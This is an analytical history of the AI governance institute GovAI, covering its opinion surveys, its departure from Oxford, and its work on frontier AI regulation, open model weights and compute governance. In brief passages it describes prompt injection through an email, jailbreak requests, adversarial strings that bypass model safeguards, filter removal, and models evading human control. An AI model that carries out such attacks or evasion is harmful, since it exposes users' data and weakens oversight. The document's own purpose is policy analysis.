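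Respondents to the 2016 survey also got the order wrong, expecting AI to work as a surgeon by 2053, before it could do publishable mathematics. The mathematics came first. Forecasts in the second survey had moved in the right direction, with the Putnam date 29 years earlier and the date for proving theorems 12 years earlier. This was despite a stricter test, since Zhang and colleagues required someone to achieve the feat publicly, while the 2016 survey required only that it be feasible.

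High-level machine intelligence itself had not arrived by late 2026 under either definition, so the public's combined date of 2026 was too early, though by how much is unknown. The researchers' date of about 2060 is still open. The survey results don't justify simply moving that date forward by the same 30 years as the mathematics, because Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between researchers' dates for the milestones and their dates for human-level AI. The forecasting errors are a better reason to distrust the 2060 date than to replace it with another.

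### Officials and other surveys

GovAI researchers later surveyed policymakers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, the second within about six months of ChatGPT's release. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. It rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats, halving the gap between the parties. Two surveys a year apart cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT, the obvious explanation for the rise, from that of other events in between. Fifty-two per cent of the officials felt inadequately informed about AI, which suggests that many of these opinions were not firmly held.

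In January 2025 Noemi Dreksler of GovAI and five co-authors published *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of public opinion in Britain and the United States, together with a database called AI SHARE. According to GovAI, the database brings together data from more than 200 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. Readers can use it to check whether a finding holds when different pollsters word their questions differently. However, the data end before much of the public had used AI regularly.

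In 2026 GovAI surveyed 185 officials about their own use of AI. GovAI reports that most government workers use it daily for routine tasks, and that doubts about accuracy and security hold back wider use. Other surveys give very different figures for daily use. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) puts it at 69 per cent among Republican policymakers and 57 per cent among Democratic ones. In a survey of 2,000 state and local government employees, published by ICMA, an association of local government managers, 46 per cent used AI at work and only 17 per cent used it daily.

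Chance can't explain a gap that wide, because even a random sample of only 185 people would usually land within about seven percentage points of the true figure. The surveys must have reached different kinds of worker or asked at different times. The term "government workers" covers bus drivers and building inspectors as well as policy advisers who draft memos all day and have more use for a chatbot. GovAI has also surveyed experts on company safety practices and risk thresholds to find out what they recommend.

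### Who used the results

Journalists and other researchers have been the most visible users of the surveys. GovAI's web page for Zhang and Dafoe's report lists coverage in Bloomberg, Vox, Axios and *MIT Technology Review*. Zhang and Dafoe also turned the report's questions on governance and trust into a conference paper, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The 2016 forecasts became a standard point of comparison, first for the American public's forecasts and then for those of the researchers surveyed in 2019.

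Evidence that the surveys changed a decision is much harder to find. None of the studies identifies a law or company policy adopted because of its results. The closest match is at NeurIPS, one of the two conferences whose authors GovAI surveyed, which began to require statements on the social impact of research in 2020 and rejected four papers on ethical grounds that year. This fits the 59 per cent support for ethical discussion before publication. But Zhang and colleagues published that figure in May 2021, after the conference had acted, and their paper describes the new rules as background to the survey question. Some of the same GovAI researchers had helped to write a guide to the impact statements in 2020, which is a more direct route to influence than the survey.

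## Leaving Oxford and becoming independent

GovAI was still part of the University of Oxford in May 2021, when Zhang and colleagues published AI researchers' views on ethics. It became independent the next month, according to *Centre for the Governance of AI*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. GovAI and a former colleague at FHI have given different reasons for the move.

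### Two accounts of the departure

GovAI announced the change on the same forum, saying that Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company. The university had told GovAI that he could not hold both posts, and that its status as an Oxford research centre depended on him holding both. GovAI therefore "opted to become an independent nonprofit". It had already been considering this, partly because it would have much less administrative work. Most of its members also worked at other universities, companies and think tanks by then.

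Sandberg, who joined FHI in its first months, writes in his history that the group left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Philosophy Faculty", the part of the university that housed FHI. He does not mention Dafoe's new job.

The two accounts are largely compatible. Refusing Dafoe a dual appointment was a restriction, and GovAI did mention administration in 2021, though only as background. The faculty's rules explain why the group wanted to leave, and Dafoe's offer explains the timing. FHI was also under a hiring and fundraising freeze at the time, which GovAI did not mention. The freeze would have been a good reason to leave even if Dafoe had stayed.

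GovAI's account suggests that the group might have stayed if Oxford had said yes to Dafoe, while Sandberg's suggests that it would probably have left eventually. Both had reasons to slant their accounts. GovAI had to be polite because it still needed the university's approval for five people at FHI to help with the new organisation. Sandberg was writing after the university had closed his institute, and he warns readers that his history is not unbiased.

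GovAI had a possible director who already worked at Oxford, which favours Sandberg's account. Ben Garfinkel, who took over from Dafoe as acting director, was a research fellow at FHI and ran its AI governance team. The university may have wanted someone more senior, but GovAI's announcement does not explain why a change of director would not have solved the problem.

### The freeze and the closure of FHI

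FHI had plenty of money when the freeze began. Open Philanthropy had given it £13.3 million in 2018, part of what was then the largest donation in the faculty's history. Much of the grant was never spent, which Sandberg attributes to the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires and then to the freeze. FHI staff joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

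Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the fullest outside account, dates the freeze to late 2020. Every former staff member he spoke to believed that the faculty's measures were designed to throttle FHI's work. One of them, Jan Kulveit, had run a project forecasting the spread of COVID-19 and was offered philanthropic money to extend it worldwide. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

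Others put some of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once its administrator and now a member of GovAI's board, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty with the monthly bill. FHI had also grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was badly received.

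Oxford has said very little. The chair of the faculty declined to be interviewed, and the university sent Ough the same short statement it had issued when FHI closed. In it, the university said that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It also recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field". Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

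That explanation is more plausible than FHI's supporters tend to admit. Each new grant or employee made work for a small faculty office, so an overstretched faculty would have had reason to freeze grants and hiring. From inside FHI, this would have looked like hostility. Sandberg himself mentions the faculty's limited capacity. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventionally academic group, outlasted FHI under the same faculty, which suggests that FHI's own conduct mattered too. Still, almost all the detail comes from people who worked at FHI. Ough discloses that his magazine, Asterisk, also receives money from Open Philanthropy.

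When GovAI left, FHI lost its largest team, and others soon followed. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom's management. By June 2022 staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had sent in 1996. The university suspended and investigated him, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, it also told him that the email had nothing to do with FHI's closure.

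In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Its senior staff had discussed moving to the physics faculty, joining an Oxford college or leaving the university, as GovAI had done. They were reluctant to leave because they valued the connection with Oxford.

### Who could overrule the director

At Oxford, GovAI was part of Bostrom's institute, and the faculty and the university controlled its posts and money. They could overrule its director on anything that needed a contract or a grant, including Dafoe's appointment, which the university decided.

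GovAI relaunched with the Centre for Effective Altruism as its "temporary" fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that houses a project with no legal entity of its own and is responsible for the project's money and contracts. The charity's trustees therefore have final legal authority over the project, even if they leave the research to its director. The sponsoring charity later took the name Effective Ventures, and the arrangement lasted about three years. GovAI dates its independence to 2021, when it became independent of Oxford, but it calls 2025 its "first full year as an independent organization".

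Garfinkel led the relaunched institute. GovAI had planned for Dafoe to co-lead it, but by the relaunch he was its president, advising and working on research while he led a team at DeepMind. Some people objected to him holding both roles. Dafoe also sat on a five-person advisory board with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the FHI philosopher Toby Ord.

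This board does not seem to have had the power to overrule Garfinkel. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) said that the board would take on "a more formal role" as the official board of directors once GovAI had separated from its sponsor. If the board lacked that power until then, it could only advise the director it was chosen to oversee, and the legal power to stop him lay with the sponsor, a charity that also housed other projects.

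GovAI completed the separation in 2024. It set up an American charity, which wholly controls a British non-profit company with no shareholders. GovAI advises the British government, but this structure puts it under the legal control of an American charity. The charity's board can now legally overrule or replace the director. The British company has its own board, but according to the 2024 and 2025 annual reports, its members were Ord and two employees, Markus Anderljung and Paul Harding. Employees are poorly placed to restrain their own director, so the American board is the effective check.

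Dafoe and Cotra left when the formal board took over. GovAI says it vetted dozens of candidates before inviting two new directors, Ding and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Ding had written GovAI's 2018 report on China and Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped to run FHI, so both knew the work well. But a board drawn from the same circle is less likely to question its assumptions.

By November 2026 GovAI's *Team* page no longer listed Ord as a director, leaving Ding, McCauley, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Toner. GovAI has described its board as drawn from academia, philanthropy and the policy community, but it lists none of the four as working for a grantmaker. Only Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is at Cambridge, has a post at a British institution.

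### Growth, London and Washington

GovAI has grown quickly since 2023. The figures come from its annual reports, and the staff numbers include researchers in visiting posts.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | about 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Expenses for the year | $3.9 million | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |

In 2025 spending grew much faster than the number of staff. Based on GovAI's rounded percentages, about $3.5 million of the $5.8 million increase went on staff costs. These costs include people on its three-month fellowships, whom the table leaves out. GovAI hosted more than twice as many of these fellows as in 2024. Another $1.8 million or so went on offices and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out a new London office.

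GovAI left the university in 2021 but stayed in Oxford, where it shared a building with FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism. In April 2025 it moved to King's Cross in central London to recruit from a larger pool of people and to be closer to officials and other research groups. It expected some disruption for staff, who had to move or commute. GovAI uses the London office for events, visiting researchers and its British fellowships.

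The Washington office took longer to open. In early 2024 GovAI hoped to hire one or two policy researchers there, but it spent less time with American officials that year than with British and European ones. In its report for 2025, GovAI said it was still setting up the office. *GovAI in Washington, DC* (GovAI 2026) announced in November 2026 that the office was open and permanent. GovAI's US policy team has five researchers, and GovAI hopes to expand it to "dozens" in the coming years.

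In 2026, John Halstead, who had led GovAI's work on how people might misuse AI, became director of research. Anderljung, previously director of policy and research, became principal researcher. GovAI's team page listed 60 people that November, not counting outside affiliates, though some of the 60 may not be full-time employees.

### What GovAI gained and gave up

The clearest gain was the freedom to hire. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic, and then shrank until it closed. GovAI reached the same number about five years later while covering only part of FHI's subject matter. Leaving Oxford only partly explains this growth, because governments and donors became far more interested in AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But an institute under a hiring freeze could not have made much use of that interest. GovAI could also set its own salaries, whereas Ough notes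 that FHI had to fit new employees into Oxford's pay scales.

GovAI can try things that would have been awkward for a philosophy faculty. In July 2026 it advertised a one-year salaried post for people who want to start a for-profit or nonprofit organisation in AI governance or safety. The post comes with $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders (GovAI, *Entrepreneur-in-Residence*, 2026).

GovAI now has to do its own administrative work, but it can decide how quickly to approve a contract. It more than doubled its operations team in 2024, largely to take over tasks that Effective Ventures had handled, and has since hired a general counsel and been through its first audit. Only about 27 of the 60 people on the GovAI team page in November 2026 had research posts. The others included managers, recruiters and fellowship staff.

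The gain for policy work is less obvious, because FHI had already done some of it from inside Oxford. Its junior researchers took temporary posts in government, several of its staff gave evidence to the British parliament, and Dafoe spoke to a committee of the European Parliament. Independence let GovAI do more of this work and choose where to be based. It now has offices near the British and American governments and lends researchers to government departments.

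Most of GovAI's researchers did not give up secure jobs when it left Oxford, either. Ough reports that FHI's staff were on temporary contracts, which the faculty eventually let run out. Jobs at GovAI are not much more secure. Of the roughly 27 researchers on its team page, 17 are scholars or visiting fellows, and its scholar posts normally last one year. Researchers who depend on renewal have less protection than tenured professors when their findings embarrass the institute or its donors.

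The loss of university oversight matters more, because Oxford could suspend the head of an institute and have him investigated by people who did not work for him. A complaint about GovAI's director would now have to go to the institute's own small board, or to a regulator or court. Much of Oxford's oversight, though, concerned trivial things such as email accounts, and there is little sign that it improved FHI's research.

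GovAI has kept some academic standing by working with people who have university posts. In 2024 its core research team included academics it did not employ, and its researchers still published in journals and at peer-reviewed conferences. Robert Trager, who leads its work on international governance, also directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the university, where Ord also works.

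The Initiative shows that Oxford as a whole was open to research on AI governance. It is named after the Oxford Martin School, which provided FHI's first funding and which Sandberg describes as working across faculties. FHI's trouble was with one faculty, and a group based elsewhere in Oxford might have avoided it. Trager's position also suggests that the university's objection to Dafoe's dual appointment did not extend to all outside roles. Leading research at a non-profit creates fewer conflicts for a university than a senior job at an AI company, so Oxford may have had good reason to treat the two differently.

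## The case for regulating frontier AI

Two years after leaving Oxford, GovAI took up the regulation of AI companies, a subject its 2018 research agenda had barely touched. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper published in July, argued that governments would have to set safety standards for the most capable models and make developers follow them. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim.

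"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control. It does not treat any 2023 model as having reached that point. The definition includes the word "could" so that precautions can begin before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. It excludes narrow systems, such as one that designs toxic molecules, because their makers' intentions are easier to see and existing law should already deal with them.

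### Why these models might need their own rules

The argument starts from the claim that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning. A model's average error on its training task falls smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills can improve suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues give the examples of modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

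Some researchers dispute this, as the paper acknowledges, and part of the effect may come from how testers score models. Suppose a model has to get ten digits right to solve a problem. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 80 to 95 per cent, and its errors are independent, its success rate on the whole problem jumps from 11 to 60 per cent. Testers who had tracked accuracy on single digits could have predicted that jump. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker also needs the model to solve the whole problem, and testers may not know which small skills to track.

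Developments after release are better evidence for the claim. Users discovered that models answer better when asked to reason step by step. Developers have connected models to search engines and calculators, and customers fine-tune them by training them further on specialised data. Tests before release cannot fully measure abilities that people have not yet learned to draw out.

Anderljung and colleagues also argue that developers cannot reliably keep a released model from misuse. Users get round safeguards with cleverly worded requests. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that cause the AI assistant reading it to send out its owner's private data. Many harmful uses also look just like harmless ones. A company and a propagandist may ask for the same kind of persuasive text, and the developer cannot see what either will do with it.

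The remaining claim is that capabilities spread. In 2023 a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to train but very little to run. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers that make up a trained model), and within a week users had posted them on public websites. Researchers at Stanford then spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though later work suggests that such copies fall short of the original. Capabilities can also spread slowly. An open version of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about two years to appear.

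Together, these claims are meant to show why rules for particular industries would not be enough. A hospital regulator can control how hospitals use AI, but not what a criminal does with a copy of the model. The paper concludes that regulation has to begin while a developer is building the model.

The claim about spread also weakens the case for strict rules on developers. If rivals can reproduce a model within a year or two, such rules mainly delay the risks. Anderljung and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on frontier models staying expensive to build. They write that if millions of people could build them, governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and protecting people from attacks.

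### Standards, information and licences

The paper proposes three building blocks. The first is a process for writing safety standards with input from AI researchers, ethicists, academics and consumer representatives. The second is information for regulators, who could get it by requiring companies to disclose what they are building, auditing them and protecting whistleblowers. The third is a way of making companies comply. This could start with voluntary certification, but according to the paper, governments would probably need more, such as an authority that could fine developers, name offenders publicly or shut them out of the market.

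The strictest option is to require a licence. A developer might need one to release a model widely, as a drug company needs approval to sell a medicine. It might also need one to build the model, which could be stolen before release or used internally. Anderljung and colleagues pointed to American rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. But they thought licensing was warranted only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive.

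The paper also proposes an initial set of standards. Developers would assess each model's dangerous capabilities and how reliably it does what they and its users intend. Outside experts would also test the model. A capability would count as dangerous only if it significantly added to the harm people could do without the model.

The results would determine how the developer could release the model. A model with no severe risks, even allowing for later enhancements, would need no extra restrictions. If the results were uncertain, the developer would limit who received the weights and watch for new evidence, perhaps for 12 months. If some uses were dangerous, it would add safeguards such as identity checks on customers. If it could not reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it would withhold the model and consider deleting it. The paper's example is an assistant that can design a pathogen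 capable of causing a pandemic and order its manufacture. Developers would also repeat a lighter assessment regularly, for instance every three months.

All this depends on good tests, and the authors describe the tests of 2023 as at an early stage. They wanted work on regulation to start immediately but feared that premature rules would lock in poor requirements. Some readers who worried about an AI catastrophe found the recommendations too cautious. Anderljung replied that he personally thought something like licensing would be necessary, and that papers with many co-authors often end up with weaker recommendations.

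### Licensing and the power of large companies

The fullest attack came from the opposite direction, in Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which argued that licensing would concentrate power dangerously. Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, had read the paper he was criticizing before its release, and one of its authors, Yonadav Shavit, helped him strengthen his criticism.

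Howard argues that no maker of a general-purpose tool, whether a pen or an AI model, can guarantee that it will never cause harm. If the law demands such a guarantee, AI companies will have to keep the full model to themselves and sell access to a restricted version. If AI then becomes extremely powerful, the few people with full access will have a huge advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them, and others will try to steal the models. If AI does not become that powerful, he thinks ordinary liability for misuse will be enough.

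This argument leaves out the paper's main case, in which a model could help a small group make a biological weapon without giving its owner power over governments. Liability is a weak defence against such an attack, because a court can punish the attackers only afterwards, and only if the police find them. Howard's warning is stronger for the more extreme future, in which a licensing board would decide who could build the world's most powerful technology.

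Others objected to licences on commercial grounds. An essay from Brookings, a Washington think tank, compares a licence to a golden ticket for the companies that get one. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, conclude that a simple copy of the American drug approval system would suit AI badly. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes an approval system in which the regulator would approve a plan before training, set the conditions for release during training, and certify the model only after the developer had shown that it met them. A start-up would find this process much harder to afford than Google would.

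Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated the problem and suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply, action against abuses of market power, and a waiting period before officials could move between the regulator and the industry. These measures would help, but the authors do not estimate how large the advantage to big companies would be or show that subsidies could offset it. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* makes the fair point that not every safety rule is regulatory capture, and that some of the large companies' challengers want regulation too. But a licence could still be designed to protect the companies that already hold one.

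Howard proposed regulating how people use AI instead. He would have companies disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure and would secure places such as chemical laboratories directly. He argued that a model cannot hurt anyone until someone uses it, so it makes no sense to treat building one as harmful. Harm does require use, but a stolen model can end up with people who ignore rules about how to use it. Securing laboratories would protect against them as well, and the paper supports that kind of measure, such as having DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences.

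He also argued that there was time to wait, citing an estimate of less than 1 per cent for the chance of transformative general AI by 2043. That argument looks much weaker now, because AI has advanced far faster than forecast in fields such as mathematics.

### Defining the frontier

Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was not precise enough for a law. It is awkwardly circular, because a regulator would have to judge whether a model might be dangerous before knowing whether the developer had a duty to test it. Some of the authors preferred a definition that covered any model that advanced the state of the art, whether or not it seemed dangerous.

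The term "frontier AI" has stayed unclear. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition and notes that one of the competing views dismisses the term as hype. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts the state commissioned, recorded that some people who submitted comments found "frontier AI", "foundation models" and similar terms confusing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, without a fixed threshold. That definition is adequate for a research report, but a company could not use it to determine whether a law applied to it.

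*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a threshold for models soon goes out of date, and favours regulating the companies that build them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also want the law to cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This is easier to apply, because a company's size is simpler to establish than a model's potential for harm. It would also cover risky work inside the company before there is a finished model to test. But a small company with an unusually dangerous model could escape regulation.

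### Harms that already exist

Howard also feared that talk of extinction would distract people from the harm AI was already doing. He quoted Aidan Gomez, a co-inventor of the transformer design behind most language models, who called long debates about an AI takeover an absurd use of the public's attention. The Americans GovAI surveyed in 2018 had similar priorities.

"Frontier AI Regulation" says that governments should also deal urgently with current harms, and that many of its standards would suit existing models. An outside test for dangerous capabilities can also check for bias. But legislators have limited time, and the paper does not say which problem should come first if they cannot address both. Nor does Howard show that work on one reduced work on the other. His objection is a good reason to keep frontier rules narrow, but it does less to justify having none.

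### Whether to release the weights

Howard believed that open models were safer because more people could study them and build defences. GovAI responded later in 2023 with *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) call a model open-source if anyone can download at least its architecture and weights. They avoided the word "frontier" because a dangerous model remains dangerous after better ones appear.

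They accept that openness usually makes ordinary software safer. To see whether AI is different, they use a set of questions from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe:

- Could attackers get the knowledge without publication?
- Are attackers and defenders able to use it?
- How many people will look for fixes?
- Do good fixes exist?
- Will users install them?

With ordinary software, attackers would often find the flaws anyway, and developers can usually fix them and send out an update. Flaws in a large AI model are harder to understand and fix. Users also have less reason to install a safety update, since it often removes something the model could do before, and anyone who wants that ability can keep the old version.

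Safeguards are easy to remove. Deleting one line of code switched off the safety filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion. Researchers have also used open models to find strings of characters that bypass the safeguards of closed ones, including GPT-4 and Claude. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot take them back.

Seger and colleagues conclude that some future models will be too risky to release openly, at least at first. They recommend that developers test before release what a malicious user could achieve by fine-tuning a model, and that governments enforce safety measures when the stakes are high.

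Seger and colleagues also look for other ways to get the benefits of openness. Developers could release a model in stages, give vetted researchers deeper access, or pay people who find safety problems. A company that does its own vetting may favour researchers who suit its interests, so Seger and colleagues suggest that an independent body choose them. To spread control more widely, companies could let citizens' assemblies advise on important decisions.

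Elizabeth Seger told Daniel Filan (2023) on his AI safety podcast that such methods could provide the "vast majority" of the benefit to safety research. She said that the report was not against open source, which she supported for most models. Filan mentioned that his colleagues had found ways to beat a program for the board game Go just by playing against it many times, without its weights. This supports Seger's view that researchers can do a lot without full access. As Filan pointed out, it also means that attackers can find flaws in a closed model.

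Supporters of open models attacked the evidence. The essay *Propaganda or Science* examined every source that the report cited on biological weapons and found none that supported its conclusion well. The best were statements by Anthropic about data that outsiders could not see. The rest relied on one experiment, which had no control group to show how well people would have done without a model.

This was a serious weakness in a report that recommended legal controls. But the essay overstated those recommendations by calling them a ban on powerful open models. In a footnote to the report, its authors say that they do not claim existing models are too risky and make no prediction about the next generation. They could have been clearer, since elsewhere they call it prudent to assume that the next generation could pose extreme risks.

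A better question is how much an open model adds to the danger that closed models already pose. In a US government consultation that drew 362 comments, researchers at Stanford and Princeton urged the government to base its policy on this added danger, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. The evidence of danger has also grown since 2023. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models already in use make biological weapons more likely, though they also call for better tests.

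Open models have become common. CFG's *Beyond the binary* reports that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. By late 2026, the best open models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones.

Seger and colleagues were right that open models would trail closed ones. But their alternatives depend on developers withholding models, either by choice or because governments require it, and this achieves little if a company in another country releases a similar model a few months later. A short delay still helps if governments and companies use it to prepare, but much less than keeping a dangerous model out of circulation would.

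### Later versions of the argument

GovAI's researchers later filled in parts of the 2023 scheme. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) considers how specific the law should be. A principle might require a developer to keep its models secure, while a rule might specify exactly how to store the weights. Rules are easier to check, but they go out of date, and a company can follow them to the letter without making anything safer. The paper recommends that governments start mainly with broad principles and close oversight, then add rules as knowledge improves. But unless officials can judge whether a company has met a principle, the company in effect decides for itself.

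In 2025 GovAI considered bank supervision as a possible model for such oversight. Bank supervisors question managers, examine records and press for changes without waiting for a bank to break a rule. Anderljung and colleagues had already borrowed from finance the idea that officials should be able to demand information and inspect premises. Regular contact would help a regulator keep up with AI, but it could also bring officials closer to the companies they oversee, which makes capture more likely.

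*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) is about people who modify a model that someone else built. They can make it more capable or remove its safeguards, and so defeat the rules that applied to the original developer. They are too numerous to regulate easily, and regulating them could discourage useful work. According to the paper, governments will therefore probably need to make the original developers reduce the risk, for example by restricting what others can change. Developers can do this when customers use the model through the developers' servers. They lose that control once the weights are public, so they have to take any precautions before release.

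These proposals all aim to control the models or the people who build them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) covers how everyone else can prepare. It describes a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, looks for possible responses, carries some of them out, and measures whether they work. It defines resilience as the ability to keep doing this well. Such preparation helps even when a foreign company releases a dangerous model or a thief steals one, so it matters more now that open models are so close to the frontier. Adaptation alone may be too slow, because AI can change faster than institutions do.

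### What the states enacted

Six months after the white paper, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) returned to the argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, calling for strong oversight, transparent reporting and effective risk management. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The table compares the 2023 proposals with examples from these laws, drawn from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

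| Proposal in 2023 | Example from the state laws |
|---|---|
| Common safety standards | Large developers publish their own safety frameworks (California and New York) |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
| Protection for whistleblowers | California |
| Scrutiny by outside experts | Annual independent audits in Illinois, from 2028 |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million for a first violation in New York |
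| Licences to release or build a model | None in any of the three states |

The states have mostly adopted the proposals that give officials and the public more information. Safety frameworks, which companies write for themselves, are weaker than the common standards in the paper. The Illinois audits go further, since outsiders will check the largest developers every year. New York's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This exempts small companies, as Anderljung and colleagues wanted, and is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend.

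The paper predates these laws and could have influenced them, but the similarities are weak evidence that it did. Anderljung and colleagues said that other proposals already contained versions of their standards, and whistleblower protection and audits were familiar from other industries. California's law uses a compute threshold that the paper gave as an example, 10^26 FLOP, but President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued between the two, used the same figure.

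The phrase "frontier AI" may be better evidence of the paper's influence, because the authors presented it as their own term and it later became standard in policy. But those who used the term did not always keep the paper's definition. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, define frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced existing models and leave out the test of severe risk. The paper's most disputed idea, licensing, has had no traceable influence.

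## Computing power as a means of regulation

All the proposals in "Frontier AI Regulation" depend on officials knowing who is building frontier models. A developer can keep its data and methods secret, but it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide. From 2023, GovAI's researchers studied what they call compute governance, which is how governments could use this hardware to find developers and, if necessary, stop them.

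*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest account of what governments could do with compute and what could go wrong. The paper has 19 authors, from OpenAI, GovAI and several universities, who disagreed about which of the policies were desirable.

### Why hardware is easier to control

The compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, doubling about every six months. Performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers kept up the pace by spending more on chips. Sastry and colleagues conclude that building a frontier model requires a large amount of compute. They name four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people.

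Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres worldwide in 2023 were as large as the kind used to train GPT-4. Satellites can photograph such buildings, but not show whether the chips inside are training a model. An owner could also build a data centre underground.

Computing power is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Data and algorithms, by contrast, can be copied at almost no cost. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict an encryption algorithm, RSA, and failed.

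Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and measure their speed and memory, whereas there is no comparable measure of a researcher's talent. A few companies also dominate the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced ones, and only ASML sells the machines that print their finest circuits. A government with influence over one of these companies can affect the whole industry.

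Dafoe said in 2018 that AI lacked the tell-tale steps that inspectors can look for in a nuclear bomb programme. Large-scale compute is the nearest substitute for those steps, and Sastry and colleagues compare it with uranium. But most large data centres have ordinary commercial uses, so inspectors who found one would still have to investigate what it was being used for.

The four properties could give governments three kinds of power: visibility, influence over allocation, and enforcement. For visibility, cloud companies and developers could report large training runs, and an international register could track who owns each AI chip. Governments could influence allocation by giving chips to projects they favour, sharing them among countries, changing the pace of progress through chip supply, or building a joint international project. For enforcement, manufacturers could limit how many chips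 a customer can link together, or several parties could each hold part of the permission needed to start a risky training run. Governments could require reports now, but some of the hardware ideas still need basic research.

Sastry and colleagues warn that these powers could threaten personal privacy, expose commercial and strategic secrets, and concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls the chips. The controls might also fail. Better algorithms and chips let developers do more with less, small specialised models can be dangerous, and restrictions encourage smuggling and the growth of rival chip industries. The authors recommend five guardrails:

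- Exempt small-scale AI computing and all computing unrelated to AI.
- Develop and use methods that protect privacy.
- Use controls on compute only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.
- Review regularly which technologies the controls cover.
- Give those affected substantive and procedural legal safeguards.

The exemption for small-scale computing protects ordinary users, but it also leaves the small specialised models unregulated. The guardrails work better for some policies than for others. A parliament can repeal a reporting rule, but if manufacturers build a remote off-switch into every chip, later governments will be able to use it, including any that care little for legal safeguards.

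### Customer checks by cloud providers

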